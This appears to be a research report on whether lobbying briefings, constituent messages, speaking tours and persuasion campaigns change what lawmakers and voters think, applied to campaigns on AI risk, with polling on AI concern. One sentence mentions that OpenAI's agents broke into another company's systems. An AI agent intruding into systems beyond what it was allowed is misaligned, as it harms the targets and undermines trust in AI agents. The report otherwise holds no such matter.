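Zelizer got around this by using shared offices. Most lawmakers in the southern legislature shared an office suite, often with a friend or someone from a nearby district. When one of them was randomly assigned to a briefing on a bill, Zelizer could check whether the unbriefed office-mate also became more likely to cosponsor it. He combined his own first experiment with the one involving the advocate, so this evidence overlaps with the results above.

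The combined data cover 2,080 pairings of a lawmaker with a bill. A briefing raised cosponsorship by 4.5 percentage points (standard error 1.9), and having a briefed office-mate raised it by 3.5 points (standard error 1.6). Zelizer estimates that every ten cosponsorships gained through briefings led to about eight more among office-mates. Both effects are imprecisely estimated, so the true ratio could easily be half as large.

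When both office-mates were due a briefing on the same bill, the effect was 11.8 points (standard error 2.9), larger than the 8.0-point sum of the two separate effects. Zelizer's published version of the study, *Is Position-Taking Contagious?*, concludes that colleagues' cues add to information from other sources rather than replace it. A campaign could test this by briefing several friends in a legislature instead of spreading the same number of meetings widely.

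But cue-taking appeared only for bills that reached the floor, where the whole house debates and votes. Having a briefed office-mate raised cosponsorship of those bills by 8.6 points, compared with 0.3 points for bills that failed in committee. Lawmakers seem to ask a colleague what to think when they will soon have to vote. No superintelligence ban has come to a vote at Westminster, and lawmakers never have to decide on a campaign statement by a certain day. The supporters who introduce colleagues to ControlAI are more active than an office-mate who happens to know about a bill, so their help may make up for the lack of a deadline.

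Lawmakers chose their own offices, so the results apply best to lawmakers who already get along. Zelizer also looked for cue-taking between lawmakers who sat at neighbouring desks, represented neighbouring districts or held similar views. All the estimates were positive, but with standard errors of about 5 points, they are too imprecise to tell us much.

In a third experiment in the same legislature, newly elected members of both parties chose bills at random to discuss at their meetings. The discussions increased cosponsorship, and the increase was largest among lawmakers from the opposite party to the bill's sponsor. Campaigners on AI want support from both parties, so cross-party meetings may suit them better than one-to-one briefings. However, the experiment covered few bills, and a presentation by a visiting group differs from a discussion among first-term colleagues.

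### Do messages from voters work better?

Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University led the two best-known experiments on messages from constituents. In *Contacting your legislator?*, he explains that he worked with coalitions that were already asking citizens to contact lawmakers about bills in New Hampshire and Michigan. His article on the New Hampshire campaign, which used email, concluded that the effect on legislators was "substantial", as quoted in Better Democracy NZ's *Does grassroots lobbying work* (2009). A review on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Writing Your Representatives*, describes the effects in both states as statistically significant.

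The Michigan experiment took place in 2011, during a campaign for a law requiring every school district to have an anti-bullying policy. Bergan and Cole (2015), in *Call Your Legislator*, randomly assigned state lawmakers to receive either no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls. A consulting firm phoned voters in each district, described the bill and the death of Matt Epling, a boy who had killed himself after being bullied, and offered to connect them to their lawmaker's office. Lawmakers assigned to receive calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill.

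This outcome matters more than a tweet or a cosponsorship, because the vote made law. But Michigan has only 148 state lawmakers, so the estimate can't be very precise. If the four groups were the same size, each had at most 37 lawmakers. A plain comparison of 37 uncalled lawmakers with 111 called ones could then be off by almost 20 points either way if the vote was close. Bergan and Cole reduced that margin of error by balancing the groups for party and past behaviour and by adjusting for ideology, but the true effect could still be well above or below 12 points.

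Bergan reports that being contacted affected lawmakers, but that the number of calls made no further difference. He suggests that state lawmakers hear from so few constituents that a handful of calls is enough. He may be right, in which case small campaigns could also be effective. But each group had at most about 37 lawmakers, so the experiment could easily have missed a 10-point difference between those who received 22 calls and those who received 65.

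Calls may work because they tell a lawmaker what voters want. Butler and Nickerson tested this more directly in New Mexico, where they gave state lawmakers polls of their own districts' opinions on a bill. The lawmakers changed how they voted in response, according to Coppock's (2014) summary in *Information Spillovers*.

Coppock reanalysed the New Mexico data to allow for lawmakers passing the polls on to like-minded colleagues, and first estimated a total effect nearly twice as large as Butler and Nickerson's. Other researchers trying to repeat his analysis found a coding error that treated all lawmakers as equally close to one another in ideology. In the correction, Coppock (2017) estimated that receiving a poll directly made lawmakers 25 percentage points less likely to vote for the bill, with a 95% range from 62.5 points less likely to 17.5 points more likely. He estimated that lawmakers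 who might have heard from colleagues were 15 points less likely to vote for it, with a range from 32.5 points less likely to 20 points more likely. He withdrew his claim that the information had spread because the experiment was too small to detect any spread.

Butler and Nickerson's own finding survives the correction, but the correction also shows that one vote in a small legislature can't settle much. Constituent contact has a better record than lobbyists' briefings, though a short one. Two experiments showed effects on real votes, and Yan provides some support. People naturally cite a successful study in support of every letter-writing campaign, even though failed campaigns may never have been tested in an experiment.

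### Can a campaign get people to write?

A British experiment tested an earlier step, whether supporters will write to their MPs at all. In July 2019, the People's Vote campaign wanted MPs to back a second referendum on leaving the EU. *Mobilising support when the stakes are high*, by Turnbull-Dugarte, Townsley and colleagues, analysed the campaign's emails to supporters whose MPs had not backed one. The campaign randomly split 119,362 supporters into five equal groups. Four received different versions of an email linking to an online tool for writing to their MP, and the fifth received nothing.

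Within a week, about 3.5% of the supporters in the four emailed groups had used the tool, compared with 0.12% of the fifth group. That is roughly 3,260 extra emails to 346 MPs, or about nine each. (Turnbull-Dugarte and colleagues give 3,344, which appears to subtract the fifth group's 29 writers without adjusting for that group being a quarter the size of the other four combined.) Traffic on a popular independent site for contacting MPs did not change, so the appeals probably produced new messages rather than diverting ones that people would have sent through that site.

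Telling supporters in the email that their MP disagreed with them, or that time was short, did not raise the average response, but past donors wrote more often when they learned that their MP disagreed. Supporters in areas that had voted more heavily to leave the EU also responded more strongly, so an MP's inbox can misrepresent local opinion.

The team did not measure whether the emails changed any MP's mind. It disclosed that one of its researchers worked for the campaign at the time, and it had registered its main analysis in advance.

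These supporters had already joined a campaign on the most prominent issue in British politics, but only about one in thirty wrote. If a British group with 10,000 subscribers got the same response, they would send about 340 messages, or one for every two MPs. The group would make better use of those messages by concentrating them on a few undecided lawmakers, particularly if Bergan is right that the first few contacts matter most.

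People can also recruit each other. In online experiments reported in *Reaching across the aisle* (Page and Ruebeck, 2023), Democrats who had emailed Congress about climate change invited strangers to do the same. All the participants believed that humans were causing most climate change. An invitation made liberals 5.8 percentage points more likely to write and conservatives 2.1 points more likely. Conservatives were much less likely to write without an invitation, so the number of writers rose by about a quarter in both groups.

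*Writing Your Representatives* includes a model in which changing the outcome of one vote takes about 17,000 messages in Michigan and 2.2 million in Congress. These are rough guesses, because the model depends on a few experiments whose evidence its author doesn't consider strong. By this estimate, the roughly 160,000 messages sent through ControlAI's tool would be about 7% of the number needed to change the outcome of a vote in Congress, even if all of them had gone there about one bill.

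### How much of this applies to AI?

A similar briefing or phone call about AI would probably have less effect in a national legislature than it did in the experiments. The southern lawmakers had little staff and met for only part of the year, so a clear one-page summary was very useful to them. A member of Congress has more staff, and a British MP usually votes as the party instructs. Zelizer himself doubts that a one-page report would change a US senator's position on a very prominent policy.

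His lawmakers also heard little from anyone else. The state had 579 registered lobbyists working for 737 groups, and none of them represented veterans. Some of the bills had opponents, but helping veterans was popular with both parties. A lawmaker who hears about superintelligence from a campaigner can expect to hear soon afterwards from technology companies' lobbyists, who will give a different account of what the proposed rules would cost.

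Bergan expects calls from constituents to matter less on issues that get more publicity and divide the parties. In 2024, binding rules on superintelligence were obscure, like the anti-bullying bill he studied. By late 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, AI executives had briefed the UN Security Council, and the American president had taken a public position against restrictions. The experiments on obscure bills are therefore a better guide to what campaigners could have achieved in 2024 than to what they can achieve now.

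However, briefings may win signatures more easily than cosponsorships. Cosponsoring ties a lawmaker to a particular bill, with costs and opponents, whereas ControlAI's British statement names no bill. Briefings that produce one extra cosponsorship in 20 attempts might produce several extra signatures in the same number. Zelizer's 5-point effect therefore doesn't show how many signatures briefings cause, and neither does ControlAI's conversion rate.

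An AI campaign could use the design of the northern experiments to separate the effect of a briefing from the effect of the request itself. In 2016 and 2017, every lawmaker received the lobbyist's request and only the report varied, so any difference in support had to come from the information. The campaign could ask two groups of lawmakers to sign the same statement, but offer only one group a briefing first. If both groups signed at the same rate, the campaign could stop holding briefings for that purpose and send the request by email.

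### Are lawmakers easier to persuade when they have no view yet?

Campaigners have good reason to hope that briefings will influence lawmakers more on AI than on familiar issues. A lawmaker being briefed on taxes or abortion has already heard most of the arguments, knows the party's position and may have voted on the subject many times. A lawmaker who has never thought about superintelligence has no such background to weigh against what the briefing says.

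The southern legislature gives this argument some support. After its joint committee on veterans' affairs closed, the share of veterans' bills that the median House member cosponsored fell from 12.5% to 4.7%. Zelizer thinks lawmakers held back because they had lost their main source of information, and his later briefings did increase cosponsorship. But when the advocate briefed lawmakers there with the same information, the briefings had no detectable effect. Lawmakers who lack information may be easier to persuade only if they trust the person who supplies it.

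Lawmakers with no view on a bill may also have no reason to act on it. Zelizer estimated how likely lawmakers were to favour a new bill from how often they cosponsored the same sponsor's other bills. The briefing made little difference among those who rarely did. Among those who did so at an average rate, cosponsorship of the new bill was 10.7% with a briefing and 5.1% without, and the gap was larger among those who did so more often.

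That pattern suggests that briefings mostly turn existing sympathy into public support. But the pattern is clear only when Zelizer measures closeness with cosponsorships from the same session as the briefings, and the briefings could have affected those cosponsorships. Records from the previous session, which exist only for returning lawmakers, show a pattern in the same direction, but it could be due to chance. A lawmaker with no sympathy for a bill's sponsor may also still have an opinion about its subject, so these results don't settle the question.

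Bergan and Cole found no clear difference between the effect of calls on first-term lawmakers, who might be expected to have fewer settled opinions, and on other lawmakers. But the sample was small, and new lawmakers can hold strong views on bullying.

None of these experiments directly tests whether briefings work better on people with no prior view. To test this, a researcher would have to record lawmakers' views before the briefings, randomly choose whom to brief, and compare the effect on those with an opinion and those without. Recording their views would be hard, because Zelizer found lawmakers more willing to accept information than to admit what they didn't know. A campaign could instead use parliamentary records to separate lawmakers who had spoken about AI from those who hadn't, randomly choose whom to invite from each group, and compare the briefings' effects on the two groups.

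## Do speaking tours and mass campaigns change public opinion?

Speaking tours and mass campaigns usually change public opinion a little or not at all, and most of the change fades within weeks or months. They have a better record of getting existing supporters to act. This matters to AI campaigners because messages from voters can sway lawmakers, but someone first has to make the voters care enough to write. The evidence comes from campaigns on other subjects, including the United Nations, climate change and American elections.

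### Six months of publicity in Cincinnati

*Report on an Educational Campaign* (Star and Hughes, 1950) describes a six-month campaign, begun in September 1947, to teach all of Cincinnati about the United Nations. The organisers gave out nearly 60,000 pieces of literature and sent speakers to local clubs, and one radio station broadcast short messages about the UN up to 150 times a week. The National Opinion Research Center surveyed residents just before and just after the campaign. The share who could not say what the UN was for fell from 30% to 28%.

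The campaign's slogan was "Peace begins with the United Nations – the United Nations begins with you". One woman told an interviewer she had heard it over and over but never found out what it meant.

The organisers had tried to avoid this result. The first survey identified the groups that knew least about the UN, and the researchers recommended aiming the campaign at them. But the second survey found that the materials had reached few of them. According to the summary in *Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge* (Tichenor, Donohue and Olien, 1970), the campaign mostly reached men, younger people and the better educated, while older and less educated residents virtually ignored it.

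The explanation is that people choose what to pay attention to. People who are already curious about the UN pick up the leaflets and go to the talks, while others throw the leaflets away, however many they get. The first Cincinnati survey found that interested people welcomed information even if they knew little, while well-informed people who weren't interested paid it little attention. Interested people also tended to like the UN already, so a survey of people who came to the talks would have found plenty of support even if the talks had persuaded nobody.

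Tichenor and colleagues generalized this pattern into the "knowledge gap" hypothesis, which holds that as the media cover a subject more, better-educated people learn about it faster, so the gap between them and everyone else tends to grow. They suggest this happens because educated people read more easily, already know something about the subject and have more acquaintances to discuss it with. In 1949, fewer than 20% of college-educated Americans believed that people would reach the moon in the foreseeable future. By 1965, more than 80% did, compared with 38% of those who had only been to grade school. The population also changed over those 16 years, and nobody measured who had read what, so news coverage may not explain the whole gap.

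A dramatic event can reach people whom publicity doesn't. In surveys from the summer of 1946, 98% of Americans had heard of the atomic bomb, including some who had never heard of the United Nations (Eberhart 2020, online at the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*).

Star and Hughes concluded that people take in information only once they see that it affects their own lives. This is close to the advice of Trippenbach and colleagues to campaign on jobs and children. But nobody in Cincinnati tried such a campaign and measured its effect, so Cincinnati is not evidence that one would have worked.

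### Presidents and the bully pulpit

If anyone can change opinion by giving speeches, it should be an American president, who can get television time and fill a hall anywhere in the country. Political scientists have tested this by comparing polls from before and after presidents' appeals. (They can't do the same for Woodrow Wilson's 1919 tour in support of the League of Nations, because there was no scientific polling yet.)

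George Edwards examined hundreds of polls for *On Deaf Ears* (2003) and found that presidents typically fail to change public opinion, even on their most important proposals. He found that trying mainly helps them shore up the support they already have. Edwards looked closely at Ronald Reagan and Bill Clinton because they had reputations as effective communicators, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Clinton and Health Care* (2012). If they couldn't change public opinion, less gifted speakers probably couldn't either.

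The Pew Research Center also found little evidence that major presidential speeches had rallied the public. It selected speeches in which presidents had asked for the public's support on an issue before Congress, then searched for polls on each. *The Limited Effect of Presidential Public Appeals*, by Annie Franco, Justin Grimmer and Chloe Lim, reached a similar conclusion.

The closest presidential equivalent to a persuasion tour was George W. Bush's 2005 tour to promote private Social Security accounts, billed as "60 stops in 60 days". Gallup found that disapproval of his handling of Social Security rose from 48% to 64% between his State of the Union speech and June. The tour may not have caused the rise, since his opponents were also campaigning hard, but it didn't prevent it. The White House Transition Project's *Potential of Presidential Leadership* (2020) lists the plan among several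 self-inflicted defeats for presidents who overestimated their power to persuade.

*The Short-Term Effect of Going Public*, by contrast, finds that opinion moves towards the president after a speech, most of all among people who watched it. The paper uses post-speech surveys and panels, in which researchers interview the same people more than once. A president's admirers are more likely to watch, but panels help account for this because they show whether a viewer's own answer changed. This finding and Edwards's conclusion are compatible if speeches cause small shifts that soon disappear.

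Canes-Wrone (2001) studied what happened to federal budgets after televised addresses by presidents from Eisenhower to Clinton. She found that appeals helped presidents get the spending they wanted only when the public already agreed with them and Congress would not otherwise have acted. Presidents could therefore win without changing anyone's opinion, by making it harder for Congress to ignore an opinion people already held.

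Campaigners for AI rules are in a similar position, since large majorities already tell pollsters that they want regulation. Canes-Wrone's result suggests that campaigners should spend less effort on persuading the public and more on making lawmakers feel pressure from public opinion. But the same strategy would probably achieve less for them, because they can't veto bills or bargain with party leaders as a president can.

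### How to compare the towns a tour visits with the towns it misses

The Cincinnati researchers didn't survey a comparison city, so they couldn't separate the campaign's effects from those of other events that winter. Communists seized power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, shortly before the second survey, and the coup might have lowered people's opinion of the UN regardless of the campaign.

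In 1952, the US Information Agency advertised the UN's declaration of human rights in the newspapers of Salonica, Greece. According to *Measuring the Effectiveness of an Overseas Information Campaign*, researchers interviewed a panel of residents before and after the advertisements ran, and did similar interviews in a city where they hadn't appeared. After the campaign they also interviewed a fresh sample in Salonica, because a first interview about human rights might make people notice advertisements they would otherwise have skipped. The results suggested that people select themselves into a campaign's audience.

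With data like these, researchers can use a method called difference-in-differences. They take the change in the places a campaign reached and subtract the change over the same period in places it did not. Suppose a speaker tours some towns and not others, and pollsters measure support for AI rules in both groups before and after:

| | Before the tour | After the tour | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
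| Visited towns | 40% | 46% | +6 points |
| Other towns | 41% | 45% | +4 points |
| Estimated effect of the tour | | | 6 − 4 = 2 points |

Support rose by 6 points in the visited towns and by 4 points in the towns where nobody spoke, perhaps because of a frightening news story. The estimated effect is therefore 2 points, rather than the 6 the organisers might claim. Comparing only the final figures, 46% and 45%, would give 1 point, because it ignores that the visited towns started 1 point behind.

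The calculation assumes that, without the tour, support would have changed by the same amount in both groups of towns. Statisticians call this the parallel-trends assumption. The two groups can start at different levels of support.

This assumption is doubtful for most tours, because a speaker needs a host, a hall and an audience, and these are easiest to find where sympathisers are already organising. Support in those towns was probably growing faster before the speaker arrived. If it would have risen from 40% to 46% without the tour, the tour had no effect and the 2 points reflect only the organisers' choice of towns. The bias can also run the other way. In a university town where 90% already agree, support has little room to rise, so a tour of such towns could look ineffective even if it persuaded most of the doubters.

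Researchers can check whether opinion in the two groups moved together in earlier surveys. If it did, the assumption is more believable, though something else could still have changed in one group just as the tour began. Choosing the towns at random would be better. A campaign with willing volunteers in 60 towns could randomly pick 30 to host the talk in November, hold it in the other 30 in February, and survey all 60 in January. Every town would get the talk, and the organisers' preferences would no longer affect the comparison.

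Even then, a small effect is hard to detect. If each of the four percentages in the table came from a random sample of 1,000 people, the 2-point estimate would have a margin of error of about 6 points. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take more than 9,000 people in each of the four surveys, though interviewing the same people twice would reduce that number.

A talk will also usually have a tiny effect on opinion across a whole town. If 500 people in a town of 50,000 attend and the speaker converts half of them, which would be exceptional, support in the town rises by only half a percentage point. A tour can reach more people through the press, but press coverage also reaches the comparison towns, which makes the measured difference smaller than the true effect.

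Research on candidates' visits has had these problems. Heersink, Peterson and Peterson, reviewing earlier work on campaign activities in general, describe a mix of small positive effects and no effects. Their study, *Mobilization and Countermobilization*, examines donations around presidential candidates' visits in 2016. Its title points to another difficulty, which is that a visit can mobilize a candidate's opponents as well as supporters. If both sides gain equally, the polls won't move, even if the visit had a large effect on each.

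### A film about climate change

Grant Jacobsen's *The Al Gore Effect* (2011) applies this kind of comparison to *An Inconvenient Truth*, the 2006 documentary about Gore's climate lectures. Jacobsen measured purchases of voluntary carbon offsets, which people buy to pay for cutting emissions elsewhere. He compared US areas within ten miles of a zip code where the film played with areas farther away.

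In the two months after the film's release, purchases rose by about 50% in the nearby areas relative to the others. Purchases in the two groups of areas followed similar patterns at other times, which supports the parallel-trends assumption. It is therefore hard to attribute the result to cinemas choosing towns full of environmentalists, because if environmentalism had been growing faster in those towns, the gap should have appeared in other months too.

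But few people bought offsets to begin with, so a 50% increase could come from a very small share of the population. Buying an offset is also a poor guide to opinion, because the film may have persuaded some sceptics or may have prompted people who already worried about the climate to buy one. Jacobsen found little evidence that people who bought an offset because of the film bought another a year later.

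### Rain on the Tea Party

On 15 April 2009, the deadline for filing American income tax returns, the conservative Tea Party movement held rallies across the country. Places with big rallies later voted more heavily for Republicans. That alone doesn't show that the rallies won votes, because places with many conservatives would have had bigger rallies and more Republican votes anyway.

In *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), Andreas Madestam and three co-authors solved this problem by using the weather. Rain keeps some people at home, and whether it rains on a particular day has nothing to do with how conservative a county is. Economists call this a natural experiment because chance, rather than a researcher, sorts places into groups. Counties that are generally rainier may also differ politically, so Madestam and his colleagues adjusted for how likely rain was in each place at that time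 of year. The remaining differences in rainfall were close to random.

Researchers can use weather to estimate how many votes each protester adds. As an invented example, suppose rallies drew 0.3% of the population in dry counties and 0.1% in wet ones. At the next election, Republican votes equaled 21% of the population in the dry counties and 20% in the wet ones. Dry weather therefore raised attendance by 0.2 percentage points and the Republican vote by 1 point, or 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 extra votes for each extra protester.

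The Tea Party study also found that each additional protester led to well over one additional Republican vote in the 2010 midterm elections. Where the weather had been good on the day of the rallies, the local movement was stronger afterwards, more people supported Tea Party positions, and members of Congress voted more conservatively. This is the best evidence that a day of public events can change politics more than a year later. The effect probably lasted because the rallies recruited organisers, who spent the following months recruiting others.

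The division in the example works only if rain affects votes only through attendance. But rain also shortens speeches, keeps cameras away and makes a rally less fun, so some of the effect credited to the extra protesters may come from the event being better in dry weather. Jonathan Mellon has listed 194 variables that previous studies linked to the weather, any of which might be another way rain affects the outcome. Rain also falls on many neighbouring counties at once, so a single day's weather provides far fewer independent tests than there are counties.

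A march about AI may not have similar effects. The Tea Party had a sympathetic television network, a major party to work through, and an election 19 months away in which its supporters could express their anger by voting. The 300 people who marched through London in February 2026 had none of these. The Tea Party result does support Humans in Control's decision to count the volunteers who stay, because it suggests that an event's lasting value comes from the local groups it leaves behind.

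### Talking to voters one at a time

Randomised field experiments on direct persuasion avoid most of these problems. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 such experiments, including nine of their own, in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). The experiments covered letters, phone calls, advertisements and door-to-door visits. Kalla and Broockman's best estimate of the effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero.

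The research found two exceptions. Campaigns persuaded some voters when a candidate took an unusually unpopular position and the campaign invested heavily in identifying who might be persuadable. Contact long before the election also persuaded people when the effect was measured immediately, but Mother Jones's summary of the research notes that the effect of early advertising had worn off by election day.

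The average effect of zero is less discouraging for AI campaigners than it sounds because it comes from general elections, where most voters already know which party they prefer and a leaflet won't change that. Kalla and Broockman found larger effects in primaries and ballot measures, where party labels give voters less help. AI rules still look more like a ballot measure than a presidential race, since Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon both call for curbs. That may change if voters begin to follow the president in opposing AI rules.

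The effects of longer conversations have lasted longer. In an experiment with 501 voters in Miami, which Broockman and Kalla published in 2016, 56 canvassers spoke to voters at their doors for about ten minutes each. They asked voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, and to connect it with the experience of transgender people. Voters in the comparison group talked about recycling instead, so that both groups consisted of people who had opened the door. The conversations about being judged reduced prejudice against transgender people, and the effect was still there three months later.

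Kalla and Broockman later tested which part of such conversations changes opinions, mainly in discussions about unauthorised immigrants. Arguments alone had no effect, but conversations that also included an exchange of personal stories, without judgement from the canvasser, had an effect for at least four months. The effect was small, about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile of opinion to roughly the 53rd.

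These results may not carry over to AI. The canvassers asked voters to sympathise with a group of people, and most voters can remember being treated unfairly, but few have a memory that would help them imagine losing control of a machine. A conversation about a child's chatbot or a relative's job would be easier to build around personal stories, but it might not increase support for a ban on superintelligence. Public talks also consist mostly of argument delivered to a listening audience, so the success of these conversations is weak evidence that a speaking tour would change opinions.

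### How quickly persuasion fades

The effects of television advertising fade fastest. In early 2006, Texas governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign let researchers randomize when and where its advertisements ran. Alan Gerber and colleagues (2011) found that the advertisements raised his support considerably in the week they aired, but most of the gain was gone a week later.

Other effects last a little longer. Endres, Panagopoulos and Green (2020) tracked what Americans thought of companies that President Trump had attacked on Twitter. The attacks had strong immediate effects on the companies' ratings, but those effects subsided after a few months.

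How quickly a campaign's effect fades determines when it should spend its money. Suppose a series of talks raises support in a town by 4 points, and half of the remaining effect disappears each month. After three months, 0.5 points are left, and after six months, about 0.06. A campaign that wants to influence a spring vote would get almost nothing from talks the previous autumn, unless those talks also produced volunteers who kept campaigning. A survey taken as people leave the hall would record the full 4 points but could not measure the later decline.

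### Agreeing, caring and taking action

A campaign can change which side people take, how much an issue matters to them, or whether they act on it. Progress on one doesn't guarantee progress on the others, and sometimes they move in opposite directions.

Presidential appeals seem better at convincing people that an issue matters than at winning their agreement. In one survey experiment, appeals made little-noticed foreign policy issues seem more important to people but reduced support for acting on them. This may be because people who start paying attention to an issue also notice the objections.

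Frightening messages can have a similar drawback. Magee (2020), in *Experiments in Advocacy*, describes two experiments by Adam Seth Levine and Reuben Kline with an email list of 101,451 people. Some received a standard message about climate change, and others received it with an extra paragraph about the threat to their food or health. Both warnings made people's opinions more favourable to environmental action, but the food warning cut the number who signed a petition by 15%, and the health warning cut it by 13%. Levine and Kline think that people who imagine being harmed themselves become less willing to give time and money.

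A campaign that tested those emails with an opinion poll would have chosen the messages that lost it signatures. Tests of messages about AI carry the same risk, because they often ask only whether people agree. Levine and Kline didn't test warnings of extinction, which might have a different effect because people can't protect themselves from it by saving money. A campaign with a mailing list of reasonable size could test this in an afternoon.

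Supporters seem more likely to act when a group pays attention to them as individuals. Hahrie Han ran an experiment, also summarised by Magee, with 3,750 members of a group that wanted health care reform. Among members sent a standard email, 3.7% signed a pledge, compared with 8.9% when the email mentioned their past dealings with the group and 11% when it quoted their own words from an earlier survey. In a separate test by phone, 1.4% of members came to an event after a standard invitation, compared with 11% after a call that referred to their past involvement and asked for their views.

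Han's results concern people who had already joined, so they don't measure whether campaigns change minds. They show that a group can triple the response from its existing supporters by keeping good records and writing to people as individuals, which costs far less than a national tour.

Health campaigns offer a broader comparison. The Communication Initiative summarises a meta-analysis of 48 American campaigns on subjects such as seat belts and smoking, with 168,362 respondents. On average, the campaigns had small effects on behaviour. The true effects may be even smaller, because the meta-analysis used correlations between seeing a campaign and acting on it, and people who already want to stop smoking probably notice more advertisements about stopping.

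Mobilising supporters can also lose a campaign support elsewhere. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Firing Up the Base Can Backfire in Political Campaigns* describes research which found that candidates' speeches to loyal supporters can raise turnout but risk alienating undecided voters once the media repeat them. Cautious speeches are less risky but do little to excite anyone. A volunteer speaking to 40 people in a library can usually adjust the message to the audience, but a famous speaker on a national tour has to expect the most alarming sentence to reach people far beyond the audience.

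## Has campaigning changed what people think about AI risk?

Americans are warier of AI than they were in 2022, but campaigns probably caused little of the change. The largest increase came between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT spread and before any of the mass campaigns began. A more recent increase among young adults seems to have more to do with jobs than with extinction. In experiments, reading a frightening text can raise worry within minutes, but most researchers didn't check whether the worry lasted or changed which laws people wanted.

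### Worry, regulation, extinction and priorities

People can distrust AI, want the government to regulate it and think it might end humanity, but still vote based on grocery prices. Pollsters ask about these attitudes separately, and the answers have not risen and fallen together. The best polls that repeat these questions over time are American.

Since 2021, Pew has asked adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 37% were more concerned in 2021 and 38% in 2022. The share jumped to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The latest change, from 50% to 52%, could be due to chance in a survey of about 3,500 people.

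The overall average stayed flat, but two age groups moved in opposite directions. Among adults under 30, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in June 2026. Among those aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% to 47%.

Other pollsters have found that concern about AI has risen in the population as a whole since 2025. Semafor reported that nearly four in ten adults told Gallup (2026) and Bentley University that AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. It said attitudes had improved over the previous two years. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives. That was 11 points more than in April 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Napolitan News (2026) found that views of programs like ChatGPT improved between 2023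 and 2025 and then worsened.

The most useful series of polls on fear of extinction comes from YouGov, which has asked people how concerned they are that AI will end the human race. In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023).

| Answer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center) | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
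| AI does more harm than good, ages 18–29 (Gallup) | 30% | 27% | 36% | 47% |
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac University) | | | 44% | 55% |
| Programs like ChatGPT are bad for America (Napolitan News) | 34% | | 28% | 39% |
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% in April, 43% in November | 36% | | |

The drop from 46% to 36% is too large to be chance. MarketingProfs reported the 2024 figure, which comes from a poll of 1,110 adults in late November and December of that year. The poll followed a year and a half in which scientists and company leaders repeatedly warned of extinction and Altman toured the world. The figure might have fallen further without those warnings, but it is hard to see steady persuasion in these numbers. YouGov (2025) later found that concern had risen again after March 2025.

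One possible reason for the fall is familiarity. The share of Americans who use ChatGPT has more than doubled since 2023, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), and people who have used a chatbot for everyday tasks for a year may find it harder to imagine the same technology killing them. But chatbot use has kept growing since the fall while views of AI have got worse, so familiarity can't be the full explanation.

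Fear about jobs is a more plausible explanation for young people's growing worry about AI than campaigns about superintelligence, which few of them can have encountered. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of under-30s who told Pew that AI would mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% to 73%. It rose only three points among people aged 50 to 64, the group whose general concern about AI fell. This comparison between age groups doesn't prove that job fears caused the change in concern.

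Support for regulation was already high before most of the campaigns started. In a September 2024 YouGov poll, 72% of Americans wanted more regulation of the AI industry, according to *AI Polling Memo* (2026), which the advocacy group Public Citizen compiled to argue for regulation. A campaign can't add much to a majority that large, and pollsters have since asked about regulation in too many different ways for their results to show a trend.

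Campaigning might have more room to change what people expect of the government. Voters who want rules but expect the government to regulate badly have little reason to write to a lawmaker. Fox News found that 39% of voters were confident in 2023 that the federal government could regulate AI properly, and 36% in January 2026, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In a survey covered by Axios' *Americans are using and worrying about AI more than ever, survey finds* (2025), 42% trusted federal agencies to make sure that AI had proper guardrails, compared with 50% who trusted technology companies.

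### How 77% becomes 6%

Two polls of registered voters from the early summer of 2026 give opposite impressions of how much AI matters to voters. Fox News asked how urgent it was for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 77% answered "extremely" or "very". But only 6% named AI when The Argument magazine asked 3,008 voters for their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

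Both results can be right. Fox asked about AI alone, so respondents could call it urgent without weighing it against other problems. Voters in The Argument's poll could name AI only by leaving out something else, such as prices or health care. Lawmakers face a similar choice, because working on an AI bill leaves them less time for other bills. The 6% is therefore a better guide to salience, and the 77% shows mainly that few voters would object to a bill.

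The Argument's poll also suggests that believing AI will probably cause human extinction hardly affects people's political priorities. In the poll, 27% of voters said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, and 25% of all voters said so without ranking AI among their top two issues. The remaining 2% are about 7% of those who expect extinction (2 ÷ 27). Another 4% or so of all voters ranked AI in their top two without saying extinction was likely, which is about 5% of the other 73% (4 ÷ 73). Rounding makes both percentages rough, but the gap between them is small.

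Small changes in wording also affect poll results. WIOD's *Most Americans Concerned About Rapid Artificial Intelligence Growth* (2023) reports an August 2023 YouGov poll in which 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. Three months later, YouGov (2023) found that only 43% of adults were concerned that AI would end the human race. People can agree that a threat is possible without worrying about it. A campaign can truthfully quote either result, so readers need to see the question to interpret it.

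Mentioning a drawback also lowers support, though less than one might expect. Public Citizen's memo cites Gallup's finding that 97% of Americans agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. 80% still wanted rules even if they slowed AI development. Slower development is a mild drawback, and support might fall further if the question mentioned higher taxes or losing a lead to China. Napolitan News asked voters to compare two risks, and 43% said light regulation of AI companies was the bigger one, which was the most common answer but not a majority.

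### What a warning does to the person who reads it

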